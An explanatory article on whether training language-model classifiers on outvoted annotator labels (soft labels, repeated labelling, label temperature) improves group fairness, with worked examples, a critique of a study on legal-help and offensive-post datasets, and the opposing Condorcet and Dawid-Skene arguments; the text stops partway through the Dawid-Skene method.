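# Do outvoted annotator labels make language models fairer?

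## How disagreeing labels are turned into training data

Many language models learn a task from examples that people have labelled. To build a filter for offensive posts, for example, a company pays people (annotators) to mark thousands of posts as offensive or not, then adjusts a model until its answers resemble theirs. Several annotators usually label each post, and they often disagree. In HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the labels were not unanimous for 48.7% of the training posts. Developers usually keep the label that most annotators chose for a post (the majority label) and discard the others (the outvoted labels). Some of the discarded labels may come from people who know something the other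 annotators don't, so researchers have asked whether keeping them would make models serve social groups more equally.

Suppose five people label one post, and four choose A ("not offensive") while one chooses B ("offensive"). A classifier, here a language model with one output for each label, takes the post as input and returns two probabilities, q_A and q_B, which add up to one. Training compares these with a target, computes a penalty for the mismatch (the loss), and changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label.

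### One 4–1 vote, four ways to train

With the majority label, the target is 100% A and the loss is −log q_A. This loss keeps falling as q_A approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels can also contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. This can happen when different annotators read two posts that contain the same phrase, because the majority view may differ between the two groups.

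A soft label keeps the vote shares. The target becomes 80% A and 20% B, and the loss becomes

−0.8 log q_A − 0.2 log q_B

which is lowest when the model itself outputs 80/20. The same recipe works with more labels. In HateXplain, a post with two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" gets the target 0.67, 0 and 0.33, with the zero standing for "normal".

Repeated labelling copies the post once for each annotation instead of using shares. The training set holds five copies, four labelled A and one labelled B, and each goes through ordinary single-label training. In *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey of these methods, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis. They also describe a more compact version with one copy per distinct label, which can be weighted by its vote count (here 4 for A and 1 for B). Without that shortcut,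 the extra copies require more computation. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. One dataset has 100 annotations for every item, so repeated labelling made its training set 100 times larger.

The last method changes the model's outputs as well as its target. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave each annotator a separate output on top of one shared language model. On the example post, four of these outputs train towards A and one towards B. The loss for the post is the sum of these five outputs' losses, and outputs for annotators who didn't label it add nothing. The vote for B is therefore never combined with the four votes for A into a single target.

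That competition returns when the system has to give one answer. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues take a majority vote over the outputs. Kurniawan and colleagues describe two other rules, which are to average the outputs or to calculate the share that exceed one half. If three outputs put the chance of the positive label at 60%, 30% and 90%, the first rule gives 60% and the second gives two thirds. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that averaging can hide a dissenting prediction that an individual output has learned. The method also requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. For HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues built outputs only for the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

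In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the field by what a model predicts: one consensus label, the distribution of labels, each annotator's answer, or an answer for each demographic group. Predicting by group requires demographic data about the annotators, which many datasets lack.

### Why copies and shares pull the same way

Repeated labelling and soft labels look like different methods, but for any one item they ask for the same correction. The gradient of the loss says how the loss changes as the model's raw scores for A and B change, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, write it out. Let q be the pair (q_A, q_B). A single vote for A has the gradient q − (1, 0), and a single vote for B has the gradient q − (0, 1). Adding up the five votes gives

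4 × [q − (1, 0)] + 1 × [q − (0, 1)] = 5q − (4, 1) = 5 × [q − (0.8, 0.2)]

The gradient for the soft label is q − (0.8, 0.2). Five copies therefore produce the soft-label gradient times five.

If the model currently outputs 60% for A and 40% for B, each vote for A contributes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to the gradient for A's score, and the vote for B contributes +0.6. The total is −1.0, or −0.2 per vote, which matches the soft label's 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The majority label gives −0.4, a push towards A that is twice as strong. Once the model reaches 80/20, the five copies cancel out and the soft label no longer moves the model, but the majority label still pushes it towards A. If the model overshoots to 90/10, the soft label pulls it back.

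The factor of five is harmless if every item has five votes, because it scales all corrections equally. If one post has five votes and another has three, repeated labelling gives the five-vote post more influence, but plain soft labels do not.

Repeated labelling and soft labels can still produce different models, because an item's copies are used at different points in training and the model changes in between. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh studied a method close to repeated labelling, in which each pass through the data uses one randomly drawn vote per item. The average gradient equals the soft-label gradient, but the gradients from single draws scatter around it. The extra scatter equals one minus the sum of the squared vote shares, which is 0.32 for a 4–1 item and zero for a unanimous one. In their experiments on images with about 50 votes each, random draws and soft labels fit the votes about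 equally well. With only five votes per image, random draws did somewhat better. On text, Kurniawan and colleagues found that repeated labelling and soft labels performed about equally well overall, although repeated labelling did better on two datasets with a larger language model.

### Label temperature

Soft labels weight each vote equally, but nothing obliges a developer to stop there. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, added a label temperature T, which turns the weight of outvoted labels up or down, and used it to test whether those labels affect fairness. The formula raises each label's vote count n to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the shares again add up to one:

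share of label k = n_k^(1/T) ÷ (sum of n_j^(1/T) over all labels j)

For the post with the 4–1 split, the counts at T = 0.5 become 4² = 16 and 1² = 1, so A gets 16/17, or 94%. At T = 2, the counts become √4 = 2 and √1 = 1, so A gets 2/3, or 67%.

| Label temperature T | 4–1 vote (A/B) | 3–2 vote (A/B) | 5–0 vote (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94/6 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| 1 (plain soft label) | 80/20 | 60/40 | 100/0 |
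| 2 | 67/33 | 55/45 | 100/0 |
| 10 | 53/47 | 51/49 | 100/0 |
| towards infinity | 50/50 | 50/50 | 100/0 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the training target approaches the majority label. Temperatures above 1 give outvoted labels more weight than their share of the votes, which is called upweighting.

Changing the temperature affects only disputed items, because a label with no votes keeps a weight of zero. An outvoted label can never outweigh the majority label, since equal shares are the limit. The boost is proportionally largest for the most isolated votes. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the lone vote in a 4–1 split from 20% to 33%, and a lone vote against 99 others from 1% to about 9%. The boost does not depend on why the annotator chose that label.

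One of the 14 methods in the earlier comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues sits at the far end of this scale. It includes a disputed item once for each label that anybody chose, regardless of the count, and so treats a 4–1 split as 50/50. (The temperature setting that controls randomness when a chatbot writes text is a separate thing, although the mathematics is similar.)

### Two meanings of "minority"

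Papers on this subject often call the vote for B a "minority annotation", which can be mistaken for an annotation by a member of a social minority. A social minority is a group defined by identity or circumstances, such as an ethnic group or people at risk of homelessness. Being outvoted on one post doesn't put an annotator in such a group, and the same annotator may be in the majority on the next post. The lone annotator might know a slang term that the other four don't, or might apply a stricter standard to everything. The label might also be an error that the annotator would withdraw after a careful reading. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives misread instructions and misclicks as examples of such errors.

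The two kinds of minority, social and outvoted, do overlap in some datasets. Suppose a social group makes up 10% of the annotators, and each post goes to five annotators at random. Group members will be a majority of the five on fewer than 1% of posts, so even if they always agree with one another, they will lose nearly every vote that splits along group lines. On 59% of posts, none of the five belongs to the group, so there is no outvoted label from the group for any training method to recover.

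Social groups can matter among the people who label a text, the people it is about or aimed at (the target group), and the people the finished system serves. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) record both the annotator's group and the target group for every label because they expect the combination to matter. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) observe that members of the group a statement targets often judge its offensiveness differently from most annotators.

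The fairness study by Kurniawan and colleagues uses no information about the annotators' own groups. One of its two datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contains social media posts, and the groups are those the posts target. The other, TAG, contains descriptions of legal problems that people sent to Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity. Practising lawyers marked which areas of law each problem involves, and the groups are those the help-seekers belong to, including seniors, people on low incomes and public housing tenants. A model that is fair on the posts detects offensiveness equally well whether or not a post targets a given group. On TAG, a fair model recognises a senior's legal problem as reliably as anybody else's, but the lawyers outvoted on its label need not be seniors themselves.

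### Measuring fairness and accuracy

Group fairness here means how equal a model's performance is across social groups, and researchers mostly express it as a ratio or a gap.

For each group, Kurniawan and colleagues score the model on the items that involve the group and on the items that don't, then divide the worse score by the better one. If a model scores 0.60 on seniors' problems and 0.75 on everyone else's, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. A ratio of 1 means the two scores are equal. The final measure is the average of these ratios over every group and label. The scores are soft F1, which measures how much the model's probabilities overlap with the annotators' vote shares.

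Gupta and colleagues use the gap in recall between groups, where recall is the share of toxic posts that the model catches. They subtract the lowest group's recall from the highest group's, so a gap of zero means that all groups have equal recall. One of their models had a recall of 0.70 for the Black group and 0.53 for the Asian group, with the other groups in between, so its gap was 0.17.

The ratio and the gap can rank two models differently. A model with recalls of 0.10 and 0.20 has a gap of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.50, while one with recalls of 0.70 and 0.85 has a wider gap, 0.15, but a much better ratio, 0.82. Neither measures whether everybody is well served, and a model can improve on both by getting worse for the group that was ahead. Xu and Jurgens complain that most fairness evaluations in this field report disparities without defining which outcome would count as fair.

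Majority-aligned accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most probable answer matches the majority label. Muhumuza and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 69% for a model trained on majority labels, with 80% on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% on posts where they didn't. On the 4–1 post, a model that outputs 80/20 and one that outputs 99/1 both get full credit. A model that answers B gets none, even if the lone annotator was the only one of the five who understood the post.

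### The question and four answers to it

Views differ on whether training on outvoted labels makes a model serve social groups more equally, and why it would. One view, which Plank (2022) takes in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, is that the labels are information about real differences in how people read a text. An older view, which Uma and colleagues describe as the traditional one, is that disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, so outvoted labels mostly add error. A third is that any gain comes from softer training targets, regardless of who cast the votes. If so, calibration, which adjusts a trained model's output probabilities without retraining it, might work as well. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tests this on cyberbullying comments by comparing a model trained on the share of annotators who chose each label with one trained on majority labels and calibrated afterwards.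 A fourth view, represented by Gupta and colleagues, is that what matters is who gave the label. Their system can give more weight to annotators from the group a post targets, whether or not they were outvoted.

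## The case that outvoted labels carry information about underserved groups

People who think outvoted labels carry information often start with texts that can be read in two ways. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked annotators which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors give before some scans, to a rare disease in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both answers are reasonable, and most medical experts couldn't say which of the two relations a sentence expresses.

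A split among annotators can also be informative about the text. Aroyo and Welty concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about using DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. The first sentence is a better example for a model learning to recognize "treats", but a developer who keeps only majority labels can't see the difference.

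They also doubt that stricter instructions help. One set of guidelines required annotators to assume that people's locations don't change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as placing her there. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with each other, but some will be giving an answer they don't believe.

Even so, Aroyo and Welty never proposed keeping every outvoted label. They flagged a worker as low quality if the worker kept disagreeing with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other individual worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers wouldn't be penalized for getting a batch of unclear ones.

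Plank supplied the terms this view now uses. "Human label variation" covers cases where more than one label is plausible, and "error" covers mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the labels can't all be right, when sometimes more than one is. Plank concedes that telling errors from variation in a real dataset is an open problem.

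The wider research programme is called perspectivism. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version, in which developers collect many labels but may still reduce them to one, from a strong version, in which they keep all the labels through training and testing. They argue that the majority can be wrong when a case is so difficult that only a few annotators are real experts. They also describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases. They conclude that the majority label represented hardly anybody well. That is a fair point about representation, but it doesn't show who was right, since a radiologist who disagrees with the majority on 11% of images may be wrong about every one of those images.

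Some perspectivists think outvoted labels are worth keeping regardless of their effect on a model. Xu and colleagues call preserving them a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and compare it to courts publishing dissenting opinions beside a binding ruling. No experiment could refute that position, but one could refute the claim that outvoted labels help a model serve underserved groups.

### Whose labels a majority vote removes

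In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) studied eight labelling tasks and found that some annotators were outvoted far more often than others. If outvoted labels were random slips, every careful annotator would be outvoted about equally often. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the task was to spot disgust in a text, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low scores.

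Only the second of these datasets records who the annotators were. White annotators agreed with the majority label more than Black annotators, averaging 0.42 against 0.37, and the difference was statistically significant. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap, so race explains only a little of who gets outvoted on this task. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators with low agreement may just have been careless.

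*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines what groups disagree about as well as how often. It describes models that predict a demographic group's safety labels from a set of readable rules. For most groups, the researchers found rules that pick out items the group had marked unsafe but the majority had marked safe. A rule can only do this if the disagreement recurs, so at least some of it is systematic rather than random error. The rules captured less of the disagreement for Gen Z, women, white people and people with degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the majority label. The rules are designed only to push predictions towards "unsafe", so the method can't detect when a group finds the majority too strict.

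Keeping all the labels doesn't guarantee that the people a system affects are among the annotators. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that collected labels are a poor stand-in for those people's views, and that having few annotators per item makes this worse. With random assignment, a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators is absent from 59% of items when each item has five annotators, but from only 21% when it has fifteen. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers to their medical task also stabilized at roughly fifteen annotators per item, far more than most datasets have.

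All this is evidence that majority voting removes some people's labels more than others'. Kurniawan and colleagues' fairness study tested the separate question of whether a model that learns from those labels works better for anybody. They had some reason to expect that training on all the labels would make models less fair, because it was known to raise performance, and earlier researchers had found that fairness often falls as performance rises.

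### How the fairness experiment worked

Each post in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has labels from three crowdworkers, who answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether it was offensive. The researchers sorted the groups the posts target into seven broad categories, such as race, gender and disability.

TAG, a collection of legal problems from the charity Justice Connect, has about 11,000 descriptions. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers read each one and marked one or more of 33 options, which include criminal law, elder law and "not a legal issue". Their agreement was modest, at 0.454 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kurniawan and colleagues read through disagreements, discussed them with Justice Connect and judged that they were often valid, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for them. *To Aggregate or Not to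 Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024), an earlier study of legal problem descriptions, gives a reason to expect valid disagreements: members of the public describe their problems in legally imprecise terms, so lawyers often read the same description differently.

The team trained two language models on each dataset, RoBERTa (about 100 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), both small next to current chat models. They trained each model in five ways, three times each. One way used majority labels. Two others, repeated labelling and soft labels, used all the votes. The last two kept the vote shares as the target but replaced the cross-entropy loss with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions, or a loss based on the soft F1 score that the team also used for testing.

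For any one label, soft F1 is

2 × (sum of min(p, q) over all items) ÷ (sum of p + q over all items)

where p is the share of annotators who chose the label and q is the probability the model gave it. Take a post on which one annotator in five chose "offensive". A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 20% scores 1 on that label. A model that gives it 1% scores 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.10. "Performance" in this experiment means soft F1 computed over all items and labels together, so it isn't majority-aligned accuracy.

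The fairness score is built from worse-to-better ratios of soft F1, one for each group and label. Six groups and 33 areas of law give 198 such ratios on TAG. Seven groups and three answers give 21 on SBIC. A weighted power mean combines the ratios for one label into a single number:

(w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

Here each s is one group's ratio, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to one. A second power mean then combines the labels in the same way.

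The exponent p controls how much the lowest ratios count. Suppose two groups have equal weight and ratios of 0.9 and 0.5. With p = 1 the result is the ordinary average, 0.70. With p = −5 it drops to 0.57, close to the worse group's ratio, and with p = 5 it rises to 0.79. The main results use p = 1. Justice Connect supplied the weights for TAG, based on its priorities in handling requests, while every group and label in SBIC had equal weight.

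### What changed when the outvoted labels came back

The scores below are averages over three runs, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | SBIC performance | SBIC fairness | TAG performance | TAG fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Majority label | 75.3 | 45.7 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| OLMo 2 | Repeated labelling | 78.9 | 46.0 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| OLMo 2 | Soft labels | 78.3 | 46.3 | 69.0 | 72.2 |
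| OLMo 2 | Jensen–Shannon loss | 78.6 | 44.2 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| OLMo 2 | Soft F1 loss | 79.6 | 42.6 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa | Majority label | 77.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| RoBERTa | Repeated labelling | 78.7 | 41.9 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | Soft labels | 78.0 | 48.5 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| RoBERTa | Jensen–Shannon loss | 78.1 | 43.1 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| RoBERTa | Soft F1 loss | 79.1 | 39.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 |

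On the legal problems, every method that used the outvoted labels beat majority labels on both performance and fairness. The largest gain came from repeated labelling with OLMo 2, which raised performance by 6 points and fairness by 10.5. All the gains were statistically significant except those from the soft F1 loss.

The results were much weaker on the social media posts. Performance rose in all eight comparisons, significantly in six, but fairness rose in four and fell in four. The only significant change in fairness was a fall from 42.9 to 39.2 for RoBERTa with the soft F1 loss. RoBERTa with soft labels gained 5.6 points of fairness, but the difference was not significant, so the individual runs must have varied a lot.

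Kurniawan and colleagues don't establish why the two datasets gave different results, and the datasets differ in several ways. Lawyers labelled TAG and crowdworkers labelled SBIC. A legal problem in TAG had nearly twice as many labels as a post in SBIC, so its labellers were more likely to include someone with unusual knowledge. The groups on TAG are the people asking for help, while on SBIC they are the people a post is about. The TAG weights reflect a real organisation's priorities, but the researchers point out that the equal weights on SBIC correspond to no intended use of the model.

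### Turning the weight of outvoted labels up and down

Majority-label and soft-label training differ in more than how they treat any one group's problems, so the table alone can't show that the outvoted labels caused the gain. To get closer to the cause, Kurniawan and colleagues converted the same TAG votes into soft labels at a series of label temperatures T, trained models on each set of labels, and scored all the models against the lawyers' unaltered vote shares.

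At low temperatures, where the targets are close to the majority labels, performance and fairness were both low.

As T rose towards 1 and the outvoted labels regained their natural share, both scores climbed, and both peaked at T = 1.

With upweighting (weights above 1), performance fell and fairness levelled off. The fall in performance is expected, since the test still uses the natural shares.

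The first half of this experiment supports the view that outvoted labels are useful for fairness. Fairness improved as the outvoted labels were restored, while the legal problems, the votes and the training method stayed the same. The second half does not support giving those labels extra weight, since a developer who did so on TAG would lose performance without improving fairness.

The levelling-off has at least two possible explanations. The model may already have learned all it could from the outvoted labels at their natural share. Or the extra weight may have amplified both useful labels and annotation errors, so that the two effects cancelled out. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the temperature boosts every outvoted label by the same rule.

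Varying T also can't separate the effect of the outvoted labels from the effect of softer targets, because raising T both gives outvoted labels more weight and makes the targets less certain. The whole curve is therefore also consistent with the rival view that softer targets produce the gain. In their conclusion, the researchers write that they "confirmed" that the fairness gains come from outvoted labels. Earlier in the paper, they write that the findings "suggest" this, which fits the evidence better.

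### Ten thousand ways to weigh the groups

A fairness score depends on how much each group and label counts, and on how heavily the lowest ratios count. To test how much these choices matter, Kurniawan and colleagues drew 10,000 random settings, each with its own weights and exponent. For each setting, they recalculated the fairness scores and checked whether the model trained on majority labels was significantly fairer, significantly less fair, or neither.

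Training on all the labels usually made no significant difference to fairness compared with training on majority labels. It produced a significantly fairer model in up to about a quarter of settings. For most combinations of model and training method, discarding the outvoted labels produced a significantly fairer model in fewer than 30% of settings, though the share approached 30% for some methods. It was highest, at nearly 40%, for RoBERTa with the soft F1 loss on SBIC.

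The exponent explains much of this. When it was above 5, the groups with the best ratios dominated the score, and majority labels were almost never fairer. The researchers discount this range because it makes any model look fairer than it is. Between −5 and 5, which includes the ordinary average, training on all the labels generally did no harm. Below −5, where the worst ratios dominated, majority labels were significantly fairer in about half of the settings.

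The researchers connect that last range with John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. They describe the two kinds of training as comparable there and conclude that the outvoted labels brought no fairness benefit. If anything, calling them comparable is generous to the outvoted labels, because training on those labels did significantly worse in half of the settings. Anyone mainly concerned with the group a model serves worst therefore has reason to test before switching.

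The average can improve while the worst case doesn't. Suppose a change in training raises one group's ratio from 0.90 to 0.98, almost level with everyone else, and lowers another's from 0.50 to 0.48. The ordinary average rises from 0.70 to 0.73, but the score with p = −5 falls from 0.57 to 0.55.

All 10,000 settings summarise the same predictions from the same few trained models, so they show how much the conclusion depends on the scoring but not whether it would hold on new data. "70% of settings" also doesn't mean a 70% chance of safety for a particular developer, who will have one set of priorities rather than a random draw. The researchers advise deciding what fairness means for an application before training on outvoted labels.

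### Why the outvoted lawyer might be the one who knows

A retired woman might write to Justice Connect because she signed her house over to her son and now has nowhere to live. Four lawyers might label the problem property law, while a fifth, who practises elder law, recognises a pattern of pressure on an ageing parent and labels it elder law. A majority vote would discard the fifth lawyer's label. If this happens often, a model trained on majority labels will have few examples of elder law to learn from, and it will miss elder law problems in other seniors' requests.

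The example is invented, but it follows the explanation that Kurniawan and colleagues offer for their result on TAG. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Lawyers specialise, and some specialisms are rarer than others.
2. The outvoted labels tend to come from lawyers with rare specialisms.
3. Rare specialisms matter more to some groups of clients than to others.
4. A model that learns from the outvoted labels therefore improves on those clients' problems, and its performance across groups becomes more equal.

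The researchers offer this as a hypothesis in an appendix. They treat the first step as common sense, and it probably is. They didn't measure whether outvoted lawyers had rarer specialisms, or whether those specialisms matched the needs of particular groups. The temperature experiment is relevant to the last step, but only through a fairness score that combines every group and every area of law.

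The link between being outvoted and having a rare specialism most needs checking, because it could hold for the wrong reason. An elder-law specialist will sometimes be outvoted because the other four lawyers missed an elder-law problem, and sometimes because she knows less than they do about property law in an ordinary boundary dispute. Both cases would produce the predicted correlation, but only the first would give a model anything worth learning.

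Expertise can also cause annotators to make mistakes. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were far more likely than laypeople to mark a relation that a sentence didn't express, because they knew from their training that it was true. A lawyer might likewise see her own field in a description that barely mentions it.

If Justice Connect has a record of each lawyer's specialism, researchers could partly test this explanation by counting how often specialists are outvoted inside and outside their own fields. They could then remove only the outvoted labels that specialists gave in their own fields and retrain the model. If the explanation is right, most of the fairness gain should disappear.

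### How well the result holds up

On TAG, fairness and performance rose together so closely that they may not be separate findings. For OLMo 2, the five training methods rank in the same order on both measures. For RoBERTa, the only difference is that two methods swap places, and those two were 0.1 points apart in performance. Perhaps the outvoted labels made the model fairer only by making it better at the task.

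A ratio between two groups' scores can improve even when the gap between them stays the same. If a model's scores for two groups go from 0.50 and 0.65 to 0.60 and 0.75, both groups gain 0.10, but the ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.80. The ratio also doesn't show which group benefited. It divides the lower score by the higher one, whichever groups they belong to, so it can rise because the model improved for people outside the disadvantaged group.

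There is some evidence on the other side. On SBIC, the soft F1 loss had the highest performance and the lowest fairness of all five methods with both models, so better performance doesn't necessarily bring a better fairness ratio. On TAG, fairness held steady above T = 1 while performance fell. The TAG result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio doesn't change when both groups' scores fall in proportion. For example, 0.60 ÷ 0.75 and 0.56 ÷ 0.70 both equal 0.80. Publishing the scores for each group would resolve much of the uncertainty.

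The groups in the TAG test set are also very small. For the group coded LGB, presumably lesbian, gay and bisexual help-seekers, the test set has 29 requests from members and 8 from people who said they were not members. For public housing tenants, it has 19 from members and 109 from non-members. The numbers are this low partly because the test set is a tenth of the data and partly because the researchers left out anyone who preferred not to say. Eight requests are too few to give a stable score for each of the 33 areas of law, and a single unusual request could change several ratios.

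The significance tests don't appear to cover this risk. As Kurniawan and colleagues describe the test for the 10,000 settings, it works across the three training runs, so it measures how much the scores vary when the model is retrained and tested on the same requests. A significant difference would probably recur if the team trained the model again, but it might not recur with another eight clients. Their effect sizes, which they call "huge" by a published rule of thumb, have the same limitation. They compare the gain with the spread between runs, so a gain that is large by that standard can still come from a handful of test items.

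The researchers anticipated another objection, that scoring models against vote shares favours those trained on vote shares. They reply that in their earlier comparison of 14 methods, majority labels beat many of the methods that use all the labels, even under this kind of scoring. The advantage therefore isn't automatic, but the scoring could still favour the methods in this experiment, which the team chose because they had been the four most successful. In the earlier comparison, Kurniawan and colleagues found that training on separate annotations or soft labels worked best across the measures they tried.

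Both datasets are in English. The researchers had few to choose from, since a suitable dataset needs both the annotators' separate labels and information about the groups, but they expect the findings to hold in other languages because nothing in the design depends on English. Whether the findings hold for other tasks seems a more pressing question, since little of the fairness gain on legal problems appeared on social media posts.

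Outsiders can check only part of the work because the team can't release TAG, which contains confidential requests for legal help. The team has published the lawyers' vote shares and the models' predictions for the development and test sets. Outsiders can use these to recalculate the scores, but they can't retrain a model or read the disputed requests. The temperature experiment used only TAG, so the most direct evidence about outvoted labels comes from data that other groups can't train on. Those groups could run the same experiment on SBIC, which is public.

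The paper appeared in a conference volume in March 2026, and no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, the nearest outside test, measures how well a model reproduces the irony labels of male and female annotators. Training on vote shares improved the match for both groups but left the gap between them essentially unchanged.

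## The case that outvoted labels are mostly mistakes

If a question has one true answer and annotators usually find it, an annotator who disagrees with most of the others is probably wrong, which is a good reason to discard outvoted labels. A label is wrong here if it differs from the true answer, whether it was a misclick or a label that a careful annotator would defend. Outvoted labels can still be worth keeping, because the outvoted annotator may be an elder-law specialist who sees what four other lawyers miss.

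### How likely the outvoted label is to be right

Suppose a post has one true label, A or B, and each is equally likely before anyone votes. Annotators work independently, and each is right 80% of the time. An annotator is four times as likely to vote A when A is true (80%) as when B is true (20%). So each vote for A multiplies the odds of A by four, and each vote for B divides them by four.

The odds start at 1 to 1. A 2–1 vote for A brings them to 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1, so the outvoted label has a 20% chance of being right. A 4–1 vote brings them to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 64 to 1, which leaves the outvoted label a chance of 1 in 65, or about 1.5%. Multiplying out the probabilities gives the same answer. Four particular annotators vote A and the fifth votes B with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192 if A is true, and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128 if B is true, so the chance that B is true is

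0.00128 ÷ (0.08192 + 0.00128) = 0.015

For a given level of annotator accuracy, only the margin matters, so a 3–2 vote is no stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote. Accuracy itself matters a great deal, as the last three columns show.

| Vote | Outvoted label's share in a soft label | Chance it is right, if annotators are 60% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 33% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
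| 3–2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 4–1 | 20% | 23% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

If five annotators with 80% accuracy label a large collection of posts, about 88% of the outvoted labels will be wrong.

On these assumptions, a plain soft label gives outvoted labels far too much weight. The lone vote in a 4–1 split gets 20%, about 13 times its chance of being right. To match the true odds, a developer would need a label temperature of one third for a 4–1 split and one half for a 2–1 split. Both are below 1, so the calculation supports giving outvoted labels less weight than their share of the vote, rather than more.

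However, 80/20 is almost exactly right as a prediction of how another annotator would vote. After a 4–1 vote, the chance that a sixth annotator would also choose A is 79%. Even if every disagreement is a mistake, a developer who wants a model to predict what people will say should use the vote shares, but one who wants the true label should not.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general version of this argument in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. If voters are right independently, each with the same probability above one half, the majority's probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 90% of posts with three annotators, 94% with five and 98%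 with nine.

The majority label may still not be the best guess in a real dataset. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when no other rule could beat majority vote, even one that used the annotators' true error rates. If all annotators err equally often on both labels, majority vote meets this standard only if their error rate is lower than the rarer label's share of the items. A 20% error rate is low enough when the labels are evenly split, but not when one label covers only 10% of items. In that case, two votes out of three for the rare label raise its odds from 1:9 to only 4:9, so the outvoted label is right 69% of the time.

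That outvoted label is the common one, though. As long as annotators err equally often on both labels, an outvoted vote for the rare label can never be the better guess. It can be the better guess only if some votes are stronger evidence than others.

The outvoted annotator may be better at the task. An annotator who is right 95% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 19, while two who are right 80% of the time shift them by a factor of 16, so the better annotator should win a 2–1 vote. The lawyers with rare specialisms might sometimes be in this position. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, report that, in general, the best rule weights each vote by the voter's competence. A simple majority is best when voters are equally competent and the options are symmetric.

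### Estimating who is reliable

Developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are, because they would need the true labels to check. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the error rates without them. Their example was a medical one, in which several doctors take the same patient's history and record different answers. The method works as follows:

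1. Start with a guess at the probability of each label for each item, such as the vote shares.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true category.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probabilities for every item, in the same way as the odds above.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

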